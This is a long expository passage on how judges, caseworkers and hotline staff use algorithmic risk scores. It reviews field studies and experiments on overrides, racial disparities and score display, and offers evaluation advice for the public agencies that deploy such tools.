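Managers often monitor how often staff override a tool. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and four caseworkers respond in different ways:

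| | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrides 20 at random | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Overrides 20, mostly for good reasons | 5 | 15 | 90 |
| Overrides 20, mostly for bad reasons | 18 | 2 | 64 |

Three of the four have an override rate of 20%, yet one of them makes 90 right decisions and another makes 64. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding helps only when the advice is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. If one kind is more harmful, the required proportion changes, and so does the best threshold for alerts.

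A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because people may agree with a score that had no influence on them. To find out whether it changed anything, an evaluator has to know what they would have decided without it. One way is to withhold the score in randomly chosen cases. Another is to record a provisional decision before the score appears. Telling the five responses apart then takes different comparisons:

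| Response | What to compare | Sign of this response |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Cases with a wrong score and cases with a right one | People follow both about equally often |
| Algorithm aversion | Decisions before and after people see the model make a mistake | They follow it less, even where it is reliable |
| Attention to extremes | Decisions with and without the score, at each score level | Decisions differ only at the top and bottom |
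| Justified override | Outcomes of overridden cases and the model's predictions for them | The person was right more often than the model |
| Shift in aims | Decisions with and without the score, for cases the person thinks equally risky | The person becomes stricter or more lenient |

Several of these comparisons require outcomes for cases in which people departed from the score, but those outcomes are often missing because of the selective labels problem. Even if every outcome were known, an override that leads to more reoffending may still be what the judge intended.

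### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011, Kentucky made a risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision but left the decision to judges. Megan Stevenson evaluated the change in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. The Intercept (2020) reported that in the months after the law took effect, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those the tool rated low or moderate risk.

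The share of defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only slightly. This may be partly because waiving bail frees only defendants who could not have paid it. Judges also often departed from the tool's recommendations. A summary by the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that if judges had always followed them, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points.

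More than half of the initial change had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. A six-month pilot study would have measured the early gain but not the decline.

The figures do not show why judges went back. Algorithm aversion is a plausible explanation, because judges see a skewed sample of the tool's mistakes. If a judge releases 100 low-risk defendants and police rearrest 10 of them, she may hear about all 10. If she had jailed all 100, she would never have learned that 90 would not have been rearrested. So even a perfectly calibrated tool could look too lenient. But the judges may also have disagreed with the policy from the start, or paid less attention once the law was no longer new.

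Virginia gave judges a risk score to use in sentencing people convicted of felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

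This was partly because judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who had a high risk of reoffending. Youth is one of the most important predictors of reoffending, so being 19 raises a defendant's score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. The Washington Informer's account of the study says the leniency probably came from this tradition rather than from an error in prediction. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the judges' departures from the recommendations as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

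Virginia's judges may have understood the tool perfectly well and disagreed with what it implied for a 19-year-old. An evaluator who counted every departure as a mistake would miss this and conclude that they were bad at using the tool. Stevenson and Doleac infer the judges' aims from sentencing patterns, which is weaker evidence than asking them. The tool's limits may also have contributed, since risk predictions explain only a tiny fraction of the variation in reoffending. Still, the state could have asked judges before launch whether they would give young people longer sentences because of a score. If most had said no, it could have expected a smaller benefit or built leniency for the young into the recommendations.

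Judges in other states have discretion too. According to *Judging Risk*, a law review article on how judges use these instruments, states have made them advisory, and there are no rules on how judges should apply them or how a higher court should review their use.

### The Allegheny tool and its fault

In child protection, the decision is usually whether to *screen in* a report of possible abuse or neglect, which means sending an investigator to the family. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help its hotline workers decide. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe how the original version worked:

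1. When a call came in, the system looked up county records on the children and adults involved, including past child-welfare contact, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health.
2. For each child, one model estimated the probability of placement outside the home, and another the probability of a further report.
3. The system converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 according to its rank, so that a 20 meant roughly the riskiest twentieth.
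4. The worker saw only the highest score across both models and all the children. For a family with four children, that was the highest of eight scores.
5. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen showed "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

More recently, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) described the tool as estimating the probability that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years.

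The score did not account for what the caller had just said, but workers knew this and also had access to the underlying records. For some allegations, such as sexual abuse, the law required an investigation whatever the score.

After launch, a software fault made some database queries return zeros, so some workers saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports from before and after launch and compared them with what workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but the fault allowed a test that would have been unethical to set up on purpose, because it would have meant showing workers false scores for real children.

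| Reports after launch | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Marked mandatory on the screen | 66% |
| Marked mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Workers didn't follow the score blindly. They closed a third of the cases marked mandatory, even though this required a supervisor's approval, and they did so more often when the mark was a mistake. They were also about twice as likely to investigate a family with a displayed score of 11 to 15 if the true score was higher. Those extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families with these underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

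This does not mean that workers noticed the errors, because someone who never looked at the score and relied on the call and the records would also investigate riskier families more often. But workers did change their behaviour after launch. They still investigated around 45% of reports overall, but the share among families whose correct score made investigation mandatory rose from 58% to 71%. Within this group, workers were about equally likely to investigate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. The displayed score therefore can't easily explain the whole rise. Using the tool may have taught workers what a high-risk history looks like, or something else may have changed at the same time, although the researchers knew of no new policy.

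Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated overestimated cases noticeably less often than correctly scored ones, but only in the highest score band. These workers had also learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to interpret the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always had a score, would do as well.

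A working paper, *Routinized Deference* (2025), compares child-protection agencies before and after they adopted predictive tools, using national data from 2010 to 2023. Adoption did not increase the number of investigations, but the share that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. The paper argues that workers under time pressure had begun to accept the tool's recommendations by default. In Allegheny, by contrast, the share of investigations that led the county to open a new case rose from 18% to 21%. The national data do not show what individual workers did with a score, so over-reliance is only one possible explanation for the fall.

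### What caseworkers say when they see a score

Records of decisions don't include people's reasons. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of meetings in which caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. In randomly chosen meetings, caseworkers could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. The county told them to look at the score only after discussing the report and reaching an initial view.

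When a score agreed with the caseworkers' own view, they said so and moved on, never questioning it. Scores in the middle frustrated them, and one caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." But the scores were ranks, and a 12 meant a chance of removal well below 50%. Even a score of 20 meant only a 35% chance. The screen also showed these percentages, but nobody discussed them.

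When a score differed from their own judgment, caseworkers usually explained it away. Some of their reasons were good. The score did not take the current report into account, so it could not reflect a fresh injury or a recent divorce. Other reasons were mistaken, as when some caseworkers assumed that parents' criminal records had raised a score, although the model did not use them. Caseworkers raised all of these reasons only when the score was unwelcome. But the score leaves out the current report even when it matches the caseworker's judgment, so they seem to have been defending their decisions more than checking them.

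The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, the caseworkers had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, they reconsidered some cuts that nobody could rule out as abuse. In the other, a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse led them to alert colleagues who were already reviewing another report about the child. Across all the reports, the score and the decision were not significantly associated.

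The study covered a single county soon after the tool's launch, and the caseworkers knew researchers were filming them. They had three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials. The transcripts also can't show whether a score influenced someone who said nothing about it. Eiermann and colleagues found no sign of principled resistance to the tool, so the caseworkers' behaviour doesn't fit algorithm aversion very well. The caseworkers looked at the score as instructed but rarely learned anything from it that they were prepared to act on.

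### Better outcomes without following the score

A randomised trial in another Colorado county, with a tool from the same developers, suggests that a tool like this can be useful. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers could see the score for a random half of families, and recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of those cases. The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which neither the teams nor the model had.

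Children in the group with scores later had fewer hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment. An index of six such kinds was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Visits for injuries fell by 21%, though the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 43% fewer to 2% more.

The teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate, not by following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before. Suppose 20 of 100 high-scoring families are dangerous, and a team investigates 30 of the 100 either way. If the 30 include 8 of the dangerous families without the score and 14 with it, the tool has prevented a good deal of harm, but the investigation rate and the override rate are the same.

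Grimon and Mills support this explanation with two further results. Among children whose cases the teams closed at the first report, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Because the groups were randomly assigned, the teams had apparently become better at recognising which children were safe. Among the children they did investigate, the share found to have an injury rose from 6% to about 11%.

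The score may have improved decisions without teams following it, because it summarised a family's history, which workers otherwise had to piece together from scattered records. With the score available, teams mentioned siblings and custody arrangements 7% more often in their notes, and used words about time, such as "new" or "prior", 6.5% more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that teams spent less effort reconstructing the past and more on what had changed. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. But word counts are indirect evidence, and the researchers can't rule out that any score, whatever its value, would have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

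The main result deserves some caution too. The tool's largest effect was about 20 fewer children among the 1% with the most harm. The researchers chose the six kinds of hospital visit in advance, but not how to combine them. Later reports and removals from home did not change detectably. An earlier draft reported that workers with the tool became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills withdrew that result after discovering that it came from including meetings in which nobody had used the tool.

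They also argue that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They could not legally test this, so they simulated a policy of investigating the 30% of families with the highest scores, under assumptions that favoured the policy. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the teams with the tool. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the tool helped the teams than that the teams outperformed the tool alone.

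The two Colorado studies are compatible, because the transcripts from Douglas County can't show whether children came to less harm. The workflows also differed. In the trial, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before deliberating, so they had less of a decision to defend.

Elsewhere, staff have responded to scores more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records. Supervisors placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Focusing on the highest scores can therefore be useful if the action taken helps the people who receive them. However, later reports are an imperfect measure of harm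 because they depend on who is watching the child, which foster care changes.

### What experiments with lay participants add

To rely on a score only when they should, people have to know how accurate both the score and their own judgment are. Field studies rarely reveal what people believe about a tool's accuracy, but Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this with online workers who made predictions about defendants awaiting trial and about loan applicants. A risk assessment made the workers' predictions more accurate, but they could not effectively judge either its accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on it more when it performed better. This held in every format the researchers tried. Asking staff whether they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to find out whether they use it well.

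In a later experiment, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether seeing a risk score changes how much risk people will accept. Decisions depend on that limit as well as on how risky a case seems. Suppose an official refuses loans to applicants with more than a 40% chance of default, and estimates one applicant's chance at 35%. A score of 35% adds no information. But if seeing it makes the official think harder about default and lower the limit to 30%, the official will refuse the loan.

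Green and Chen found shifts of this kind among 2,140 lay participants. In the loan task, the risk assessment made people more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. In the bail task, it made them respond more strongly to differences in risk. These shifts counteracted the potential benefit of more accurate predictions. Giving risk more weight may be justified, but it changes policy without debate or approval.

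There are hints of the same shift in aims among professionals. Both reversals in Douglas County were towards more caution. Eiermann and colleagues report that in the wider trial there, caseworkers with the score became slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but no more likely to close low-risk ones. In Grimon and Mills's trial, however, the number of investigations did not rise. A fixed number of investigators may prevent such a shift from showing up in the totals.

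Unlike professionals, lay participants see only a short written summary. They have no courtroom or phone call from which to learn something the model doesn't know, and without such information an experiment can hardly show a justified override. They also have no experience of the job, and nobody is hurt if they are wrong. Judges have to answer publicly for their decisions, which may protect them from automation bias but could make them more afraid of releasing someone.

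Yet professionals also misjudge how much to rely on a model, as did most of the judges in Angelova's study and many of the radiologists in Agarwal's. It seems reasonable to use experiments with lay people to discover what could go wrong and to rule out confusing designs cheaply. The size of an effect, such as the 8.3%, should be measured in the people who will use the tool.

### What to find out about users first

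A team can start by interviewing staff, but staff can be wrong about how a tool affects their decisions. *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, covers differences between the perceived and actual effects of such models. The team should also watch staff at work and ask them to decide some past cases while explaining their reasoning.

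A team can use the past cases to learn what people are trying to achieve. It could give judges pairs of cases with the same risk that differ in one respect, such as the defendant's age. If the judges consistently treat the two differently, they are pursuing an aim that the score leaves out. Whoever sets the policy can then decide whether that aim is legitimate. A legitimate aim belongs in the recommendation. If the aim is rejected, the team should expect a dispute that a more accurate model won't settle.

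The team also needs a list of what staff know that the model doesn't, and a list of what the model uses, because caseworkers in Douglas County were wrong about what their model used. To test whether the staff's extra information is useful, the team can have them predict the outcomes of past cases with and without it. If caseworkers' predictions are no better after reading the caller's account, overrides based on such accounts will probably add mistakes. If the predictions are much better, staff will need the freedom and time to override.

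The easiest way to see someone's incentives is often to ask what happens to them after each kind of error. A caseworker may face an inquiry if a child dies after she closed the case, but hear nothing about a needless investigation. If the child had a high score, such as 19, closing the case would look even worse in hindsight. In one Douglas County meeting, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision "because of the score". Requiring approval for overrides adds to the pressure to follow the score, which is helpful if the score is usually right but harmful if staff often know better.

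Finally, the team should find out how staff learn that they, or the model, were wrong. Hotline workers may never hear about a family after closing its case, and judges hear mostly about the people they released. Some of the missing feedback is already in the records. Grimon and Mills calculate that in California, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated. An agency could send such cases back to the workers who closed them, along with a sample of closed cases in which nothing further happened, so that they don't learn only from failures. Staff also need a way to report a score that looks wrong. In Allegheny, workers often made the right decision despite a faulty score, but the database still needed to be fixed.

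## Checking whether a fair model leads to fair decisions

Virginia's judges departed from risk scores to spare young defendants. If people depart from a score more often for one racial group than for another, a model that treats the groups alike can still lead to unequal decisions. Suppose a model recommends release for 100 people in each of two groups, and a judge overrides some of the recommendations:

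| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the model recommends releasing | 100 | 100 |
| People the judge detains anyway | 10 | 20 |
| People the judge releases | 90 | 80 |

The recommendations were identical, but group B's detention rate was twice group A's. No test of the model alone could reveal this, because the difference arises after the model produces its output.

These figures don't prove that the judge was unfair. More people in group B may have threatened a witness, and the judge may have had that information when the model didn't. The gap also looks larger or smaller depending on whether an auditor counts releases or detentions. American employment guidelines treat a selection rate for a protected group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact, according to CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a report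 from a workshop of computer scientists, economists and legal experts. If a court applied that rule to releases, the judge would pass, because group B's release rate of 80% is 89% of group A's 90%. An auditor who counted detentions would find that group B was detained at twice the rate of group A.

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, argue that only a whole decision system can be fair or unfair, since a prediction affects nobody until someone acts on it. Developers often try to make a system fair by altering the training data or adding a fairness constraint to training, but either method guarantees fair decisions only if a fixed rule turns each score into a decision. A judge who also considers other things can undo the adjustment without knowing it was made.

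A model with unequal scores can still improve on current practice. CCC cites a case where algorithmic résumé screening reduced discrimination against non-traditional candidates.

### When the person fills in what the model leaves out

Developers often leave race or sex out of a model so that people who are otherwise alike get the same score. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, prove that this can backfire when the model advises a person with mistaken beliefs. They assume the following:

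- The decision-maker wants to predict accurately, but believes that the two groups differ more than they really do.
- She knows which group each person belongs to.
- Evidence can change her mind, and she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability.
- She considers one prediction at a time, so she can't discover differences between groups by comparing many of them.
- The predictions are averages from unbiased past records, with enough people from each group.

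In this invented example, the defendants differ only in which group they belong to. The judge gives equal weight to her earlier belief and the model's evidence.

| Risk of missing court | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 22% | 18% | 4 points |
| Judge's belief without a model | 36% | 16% | 20 points |
| Model without group information | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Judge with that model | 33% | 13% | 20 points |
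| Model with group information | 22% | 18% | 4 points |
| Judge with that model | 29% | 17% | 12 points |

The judge had expected defendants to have an average risk of 26%. The model without group information predicts 20%, so she lowers her average halfway, to 23%. But that prediction contains no evidence about how the groups differ, so she still believes that group A is 20 points riskier than group B. The model with group information lets her correct each belief separately. Her estimate for group A falls from 36% to 29%, halfway to the model's 22%, and her estimate for group B rises from 16% to 17%, halfway to the model's 18%.

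Let δ be the gap she believes in, Δ the true gap, and *w* the weight she gives to the model's evidence, from 0 to 1. In the simplest version of the model by Gillis and colleagues, the average gap in her decisions is

- without group information: δ
- with group information: (1 − *w*) × δ + *w* × Δ, where *w* = *n*τ² / (*n*τ² + 2σ²)

Here *n* is the number of past records, τ² is how unsure the judge is of her beliefs, and σ² is how much outcomes vary between similar people. More records bring her beliefs closer to the truth, but a judge who is almost certain of her beliefs (a τ² near zero) will hardly change them.

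Leaving out group information would reduce the gap from 4 points to zero if the model made the decisions, but it increases the gap from 12 points to 20 when the judge makes them. In this example, the model without group information fails to correct the judge's existing bias but does not add to it. With enough data, including group information also makes the judge's decisions more accurate, so the usual trade-off between accuracy and equality disappears.

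The result applies when the judge has mistaken beliefs, but more information won't help if the judge simply wants to be harsher on group A. If police have arrested group A more often for the same behaviour, the records are biased, and a model that uses group information will mislead the judge about how the groups differ. The law may also forbid using race. Gillis and colleagues expect the same reversal when developers remove close proxies for group membership, and when the decision is yes or no, but they leave the full treatment of yes-or-no decisions to later work.

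They also ran an experiment in which 1,241 online participants guessed how well people had done on a maths test. Participants saw each person's age, gender and education, and the average score of other test-takers. For some participants, that average combined men and women, while for others it covered only the test-taker's own gender. Women had done better overall, but participants who saw the combined average guessed that men had. When participants saw separate averages, their guesses for men and women did not differ significantly.

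These results only partly support the theory, and Gillis and colleagues call them preliminary. Participants given the combined averages rated men and women of the same age and education about equally. They seem to have misunderstood how education relates to scores for each gender, rather than believed that a woman would do worse than a similar man.

### Experiments and courts where people widened the gap

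Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested whether people use the same score differently for Black and white defendants. They recruited 554 online workers, who each read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant, if released, would be rearrested or miss court. Every profile included the defendant's race. Some participants also saw a risk score from a model that did not use race. Because participants with and without the score judged the same 500 defendants, the researchers could measure its influence:

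Influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) / (score − average estimate without it)

For example, if people estimate 30% without the score, the score is 40%, and people who see it estimate 37%, its influence is 0.7.

When the score was lower than participants' own estimates, it had about the same influence for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, a relative difference of 25.9% (p = 0.02). Participants also estimated a higher risk than the score 30% of the time for Black defendants, compared with 22% for white defendants.

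A defendant's race directly affected how strongly a higher score influenced participants. But race did not significantly predict whether participants went above the score once the researchers accounted for the rest of the defendant's profile. Participants went above it more often for defendants with prior arrests, convictions or missed court dates, which were more common among the Black defendants. The score already reflected those facts, so participants were counting them twice, which can widen a racial gap even when people aren't responding to race itself.

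The effects were modest in absolute terms. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, it raised those estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. Across defendants, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). The score also made predictions more accurate by a similar amount for both races.

Real judges have shown a similar pattern. Albright (2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. The Intercept reports that judges there were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson told the outlet that judges interpreted "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black ones. According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues,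 2022), Albright's results suggested that the racial gap was wider than in judges' earlier decisions and wider than the tool's recommendations alone would have produced.

Stevenson's evaluation of the Kentucky reform found no effect on racial disparities, as Green and Chen note. The evidence that judges treated the same label differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that the reform widened the racial gap overall. Most of the judges in Angelova's study also widened a racial gap.

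### Hotline workers who narrowed it

Cheng and colleagues found the opposite in Allegheny County. They compared the hotline workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. Under that policy, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with a gap of 9 points under the workers' decisions.

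The county then sent the researchers a corrected dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations:

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
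| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The workers reduced the gap by 10.8 points compared with the tool alone, but it barely changed from their own earlier decisions. The paper's title accurately describes an improvement over using the tool alone, which the county never did. The table gives little reason to think that introducing the tool made investigations either more or less equal.

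The hypothetical policy would also have investigated more children overall, about 58% compared with the workers' 47%, but the higher rate doesn't seem to explain its larger gap. The tool marked 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children for mandatory investigation. Investigating only those children would have meant far fewer investigations but still left a gap of 11.7 points.

Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed workers, and concluded that the workers narrowed the gap by considering the whole report and allowing for the tool's limitations. In GroupLens' blog post about the research, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one worker dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as having "nothing to do with what's going on today". If Black parents are more likely to have old criminal records, ignoring those records will narrow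 the gap even if the worker isn't thinking about race.

A narrower gap is not necessarily fairer. Cheng and colleagues point out that one group of children may be at greater risk, and that an investigation can harm a family but can also lead to useful services. Comparing accuracy could help settle the matter, but the result reversed when the data were corrected. The tool alone was more accurate than the workers in the original data (51.0% to 46.5%) but less accurate in the corrected data (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

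The randomised trial by Grimon and Mills is a better comparison because teams with and without the score worked over the same period. Among children with low scores, access to the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations. The researchers suggest that workers had been judging Black children partly by a stereotype, and that seeing a low score led them to compare the child with other low-risk children instead. They also note that the workers they spoke to were culturally sensitive and wanted greater equality, so the tool might not have this effect elsewhere.

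### Why the results differ

Some of the difference between Kentucky and Allegheny may come from the size of each tool's racial gap rather than from how people used the tool. Kentucky's tool recommended release without bail for 90% of defendants, so most people in both racial groups got the same recommendation and judges had little gap to narrow. Allegheny's tool gave Black children high scores much more often. If workers had ignored the scores completely, the gap in their decisions would have stayed at its earlier 7.8 points, well below the tool's 17.9. Their decisions moved closer to the scores after launch, so they did not ignore them completely, but a gap narrower than the tool's is still weak evidence that people are correcting the tool.

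What people know also matters. Allegheny's workers had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could tell when an old record was irrelevant. Participants in *Disparate Interactions* had little information that the model hadn't already used, so they were likely to count the same facts twice. Kentucky's judges knew more than those participants but decided bail in minutes.

A vague label leaves more room for personal beliefs. Caseworkers in Douglas County found mid-range scores uninformative, and Kentucky's "moderate" label may have had the same problem. A judge who can't decide from the label has to rely on something else, which may include mistaken beliefs about the defendant's group, as in the theory by Gillis and colleagues.

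Blame may also affect judges' decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied what changed in June 2011, when Kentucky began recommending no cash bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could already see the risk levels, but adding the recommendations made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in cases near the high-risk threshold. This fits the idea that a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if something goes wrong. If judges expected more blame for releasing Black defendants, they might follow lenient recommendations less often for them, but this is speculation.

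An office's pattern of decisions can also change as staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that newer workers' decisions were closer to the scores than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. If an agency relies on experienced staff to correct a tool's racial gap, the gap could therefore grow as those staff retire. The study found no evidence that the relationship between experience and decisions differed by race, so this is only a possibility, but it is a reason to keep measuring the gap.

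### What to measure, and against what

For each group and each score level, a team should record what the model recommended, what the person decided and what happened afterwards. It also needs records of the same kind of decisions from before launch. A pilot, such as the one Amsterdam ran for its welfare model, is a good time to start collecting this data.

Auditors need to count overrides towards harsher and more lenient decisions separately. In *Disparate Interactions*, participants departed from the score in 59.2% of their estimates for each race, but the direction of those departures differed by race. Auditors also need to count overrides within each score level, because people override some levels more than others. If judges override moderate scores more often, a group with many moderate scores could have more overrides even if judges treat everyone with the same score alike.

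The resulting gap should then be compared both with the gap the model's recommendations alone would produce and with the gap before the model was introduced. Suppose a court's detention rates differed by 10 percentage points between two groups before it had a model, the recommendations alone would produce a gap of 2 points, and judges using the model produce a gap of 6. The judges' gap is three times the model's, but 4 points smaller than the gap before the model. The first comparison shows whether overrides are a problem worth fixing, and the second comes closer to showing whether the court should have introduced the model. The second can mislead if policing or staffing changed at the same time, so randomly withholding the score in some cases gives a better comparison where the law allows it.

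Consequences are harder to compare, because average outcomes can differ between groups even when a judge applies the same risk limit to both. Suppose police rearrest 9 of the 90 people the judge released in group A (10%) and 4 of the 80 in group B (5%). The judge may have required a lower risk from group B before releasing anyone, or group B may contain more people at very low risk, who pull down its average. To tell whether she applied the same limit, we need to compare the risk of the people she only just decided to release in each group.

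The selective labels problem makes this worse because we don't know what the people in jail would have done if released. The rate for the full group could be anywhere from 9% to 19% in group A and from 4% to 24% in group B, so we can't tell from the records which group was riskier. Comparing lenient and strict judges, as in the New York bail study, can narrow these ranges. In child protection, hospital records can show harm whether or not anyone investigated the family, but only if someone took the child to hospital.

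A more common problem is that the groups are small. In the opening example, with 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference in detention runs from about 0 to 20 points. With 30 people in each group and the same rates, it runs from about −8 to 28 points. A court needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between detention rates of 10% and 20%, and about 3,800 in each group for a difference between 10% and 12%. Dividing the cases by score level leaves even fewer people in each comparison.

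A county with few cases may wait years for a clear result, and until then "no significant difference" is weak evidence that staff treat the groups alike. The county should report the confidence interval as well as the gap between groups. It can also have someone read every override, with the person's race hidden where possible, and check whether staff accepted a reason for one group that they rejected for the other. If staff counted an old conviction against one family but dismissed it for another, the county has something to fix, even if it has too few cases for the difference to show in the totals.

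## Choosing how the score is shown and when

Some of the trouble staff had with scores, such as Kentucky's vague "moderate" label and the misread ranks in Douglas County, came from how the scores were displayed. Changing a screen takes much less work than retraining a model, so the display is a natural place to start. Researchers have tested many of the options, often in short experiments with online workers, and several popular ones have done little to improve accuracy.

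### A probability, a level or a recommendation

The same model output could appear as "12% risk of sepsis", "high risk" or "order a blood test". *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gray, Page and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 130 papers on clinical tools that were in use or open to the public. In 96 of the papers, the tool gave a number, usually a probability. In about half, it gave a category, usually a risk level, and in a quarter it gave both.

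A probability lets people weigh consequences that the model leaves out. At a 12% risk, a doctor might order a scan for one patient but not for another who reacts badly to the contrast dye. This only works if the model is well calibrated and the doctor knows what the number refers to. Gray and colleagues tried a tool for sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and it returned "30.9% - low risk". That could mean that 31% of similar patients have the disorder, or that this patient has it on 31% of nights or for 31% of the time she is asleep. A *natural frequency* is clearer: "Of 100 patients like this one, 31 have sleep apnoea on at least some nights." The review cites only six tools that used one.

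A level is quicker to read but hides differences in risk. With a threshold of 10%, a patient at 11% gets the same level as one at 60%, but a different level from one at 9%. The threshold may also be poorly justified. Only 35 papers in the review explained how the developers had turned scores into categories, and 17 of those had used an arbitrary cut-off. One tool called everyone below 50% low risk, so a patient with a 45% chance of the event would have got the most reassuring label. Gray and colleagues warn that doctors may take "high risk" as an instruction to act, even though whoever set the threshold may never have considered the downsides of acting.

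A recommendation is an instruction to act, so its designers have to consider the consequences. They can also build in aims such as leniency towards young defendants. Recommendations seem to influence people more than risk levels do, judging by what happened when Kentucky added them to the levels judges could already see. That influence is useful if the policy is sound and staff have little time, but less so when staff often have information the model lacks, because a recommendation alone doesn't show how close the case was to a different one.

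Showing the number next to the recommendation partly solves this problem. A discharge nurse might read, "Home visit recommended. Of 100 patients like this one, 16 return within a month. The hospital offers visits when that number is 15 or higher." She can see that the case is borderline and that something she noticed on the ward could reasonably change the answer.

A tool can also show no prediction at all. In *Beyond End Predictions*, Buçinca, Chouldechova and colleagues (2022) argue that developers supply predictions mainly because machine learning makes them easy to produce, and that relevant information would help many decision-makers more. They cite an experiment in which people learned about a task from an AI's explanations only when the AI did not also give them the answer. The paper is a short position paper with no new data, but its argument is consistent with the Colorado trial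 by Grimon and Mills, where the score seemed to help by summarising a family's history, not by telling teams what to do. A well-organised summary might have provided some of the same benefit without a score, though the trial did not test one.

### Stating how uncertain the score is

A risk of 12% expresses uncertainty about whether the event will happen, but the 12% is itself uncertain. Developers train a model on limited data, and other reasonable choices during development would have given the same patient a different score. An interval can show this second kind of uncertainty. Gray and colleagues point out that a sleep apnoea risk of 29% to 33% suggests a stable result, whereas 5% to 95% means the doctor should not rely on the model.

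Suppose treatment is worthwhile above a 10% risk, and the model's best estimate is 12%. If the doctor has to act on the score alone, she should treat the patient whether the interval around that estimate is 11% to 13% or 3% to 40%. The interval matters if she can also examine the patient, because she should give her own findings more weight when it is wide. So intervals are most useful to people who have other evidence and time to consider it.

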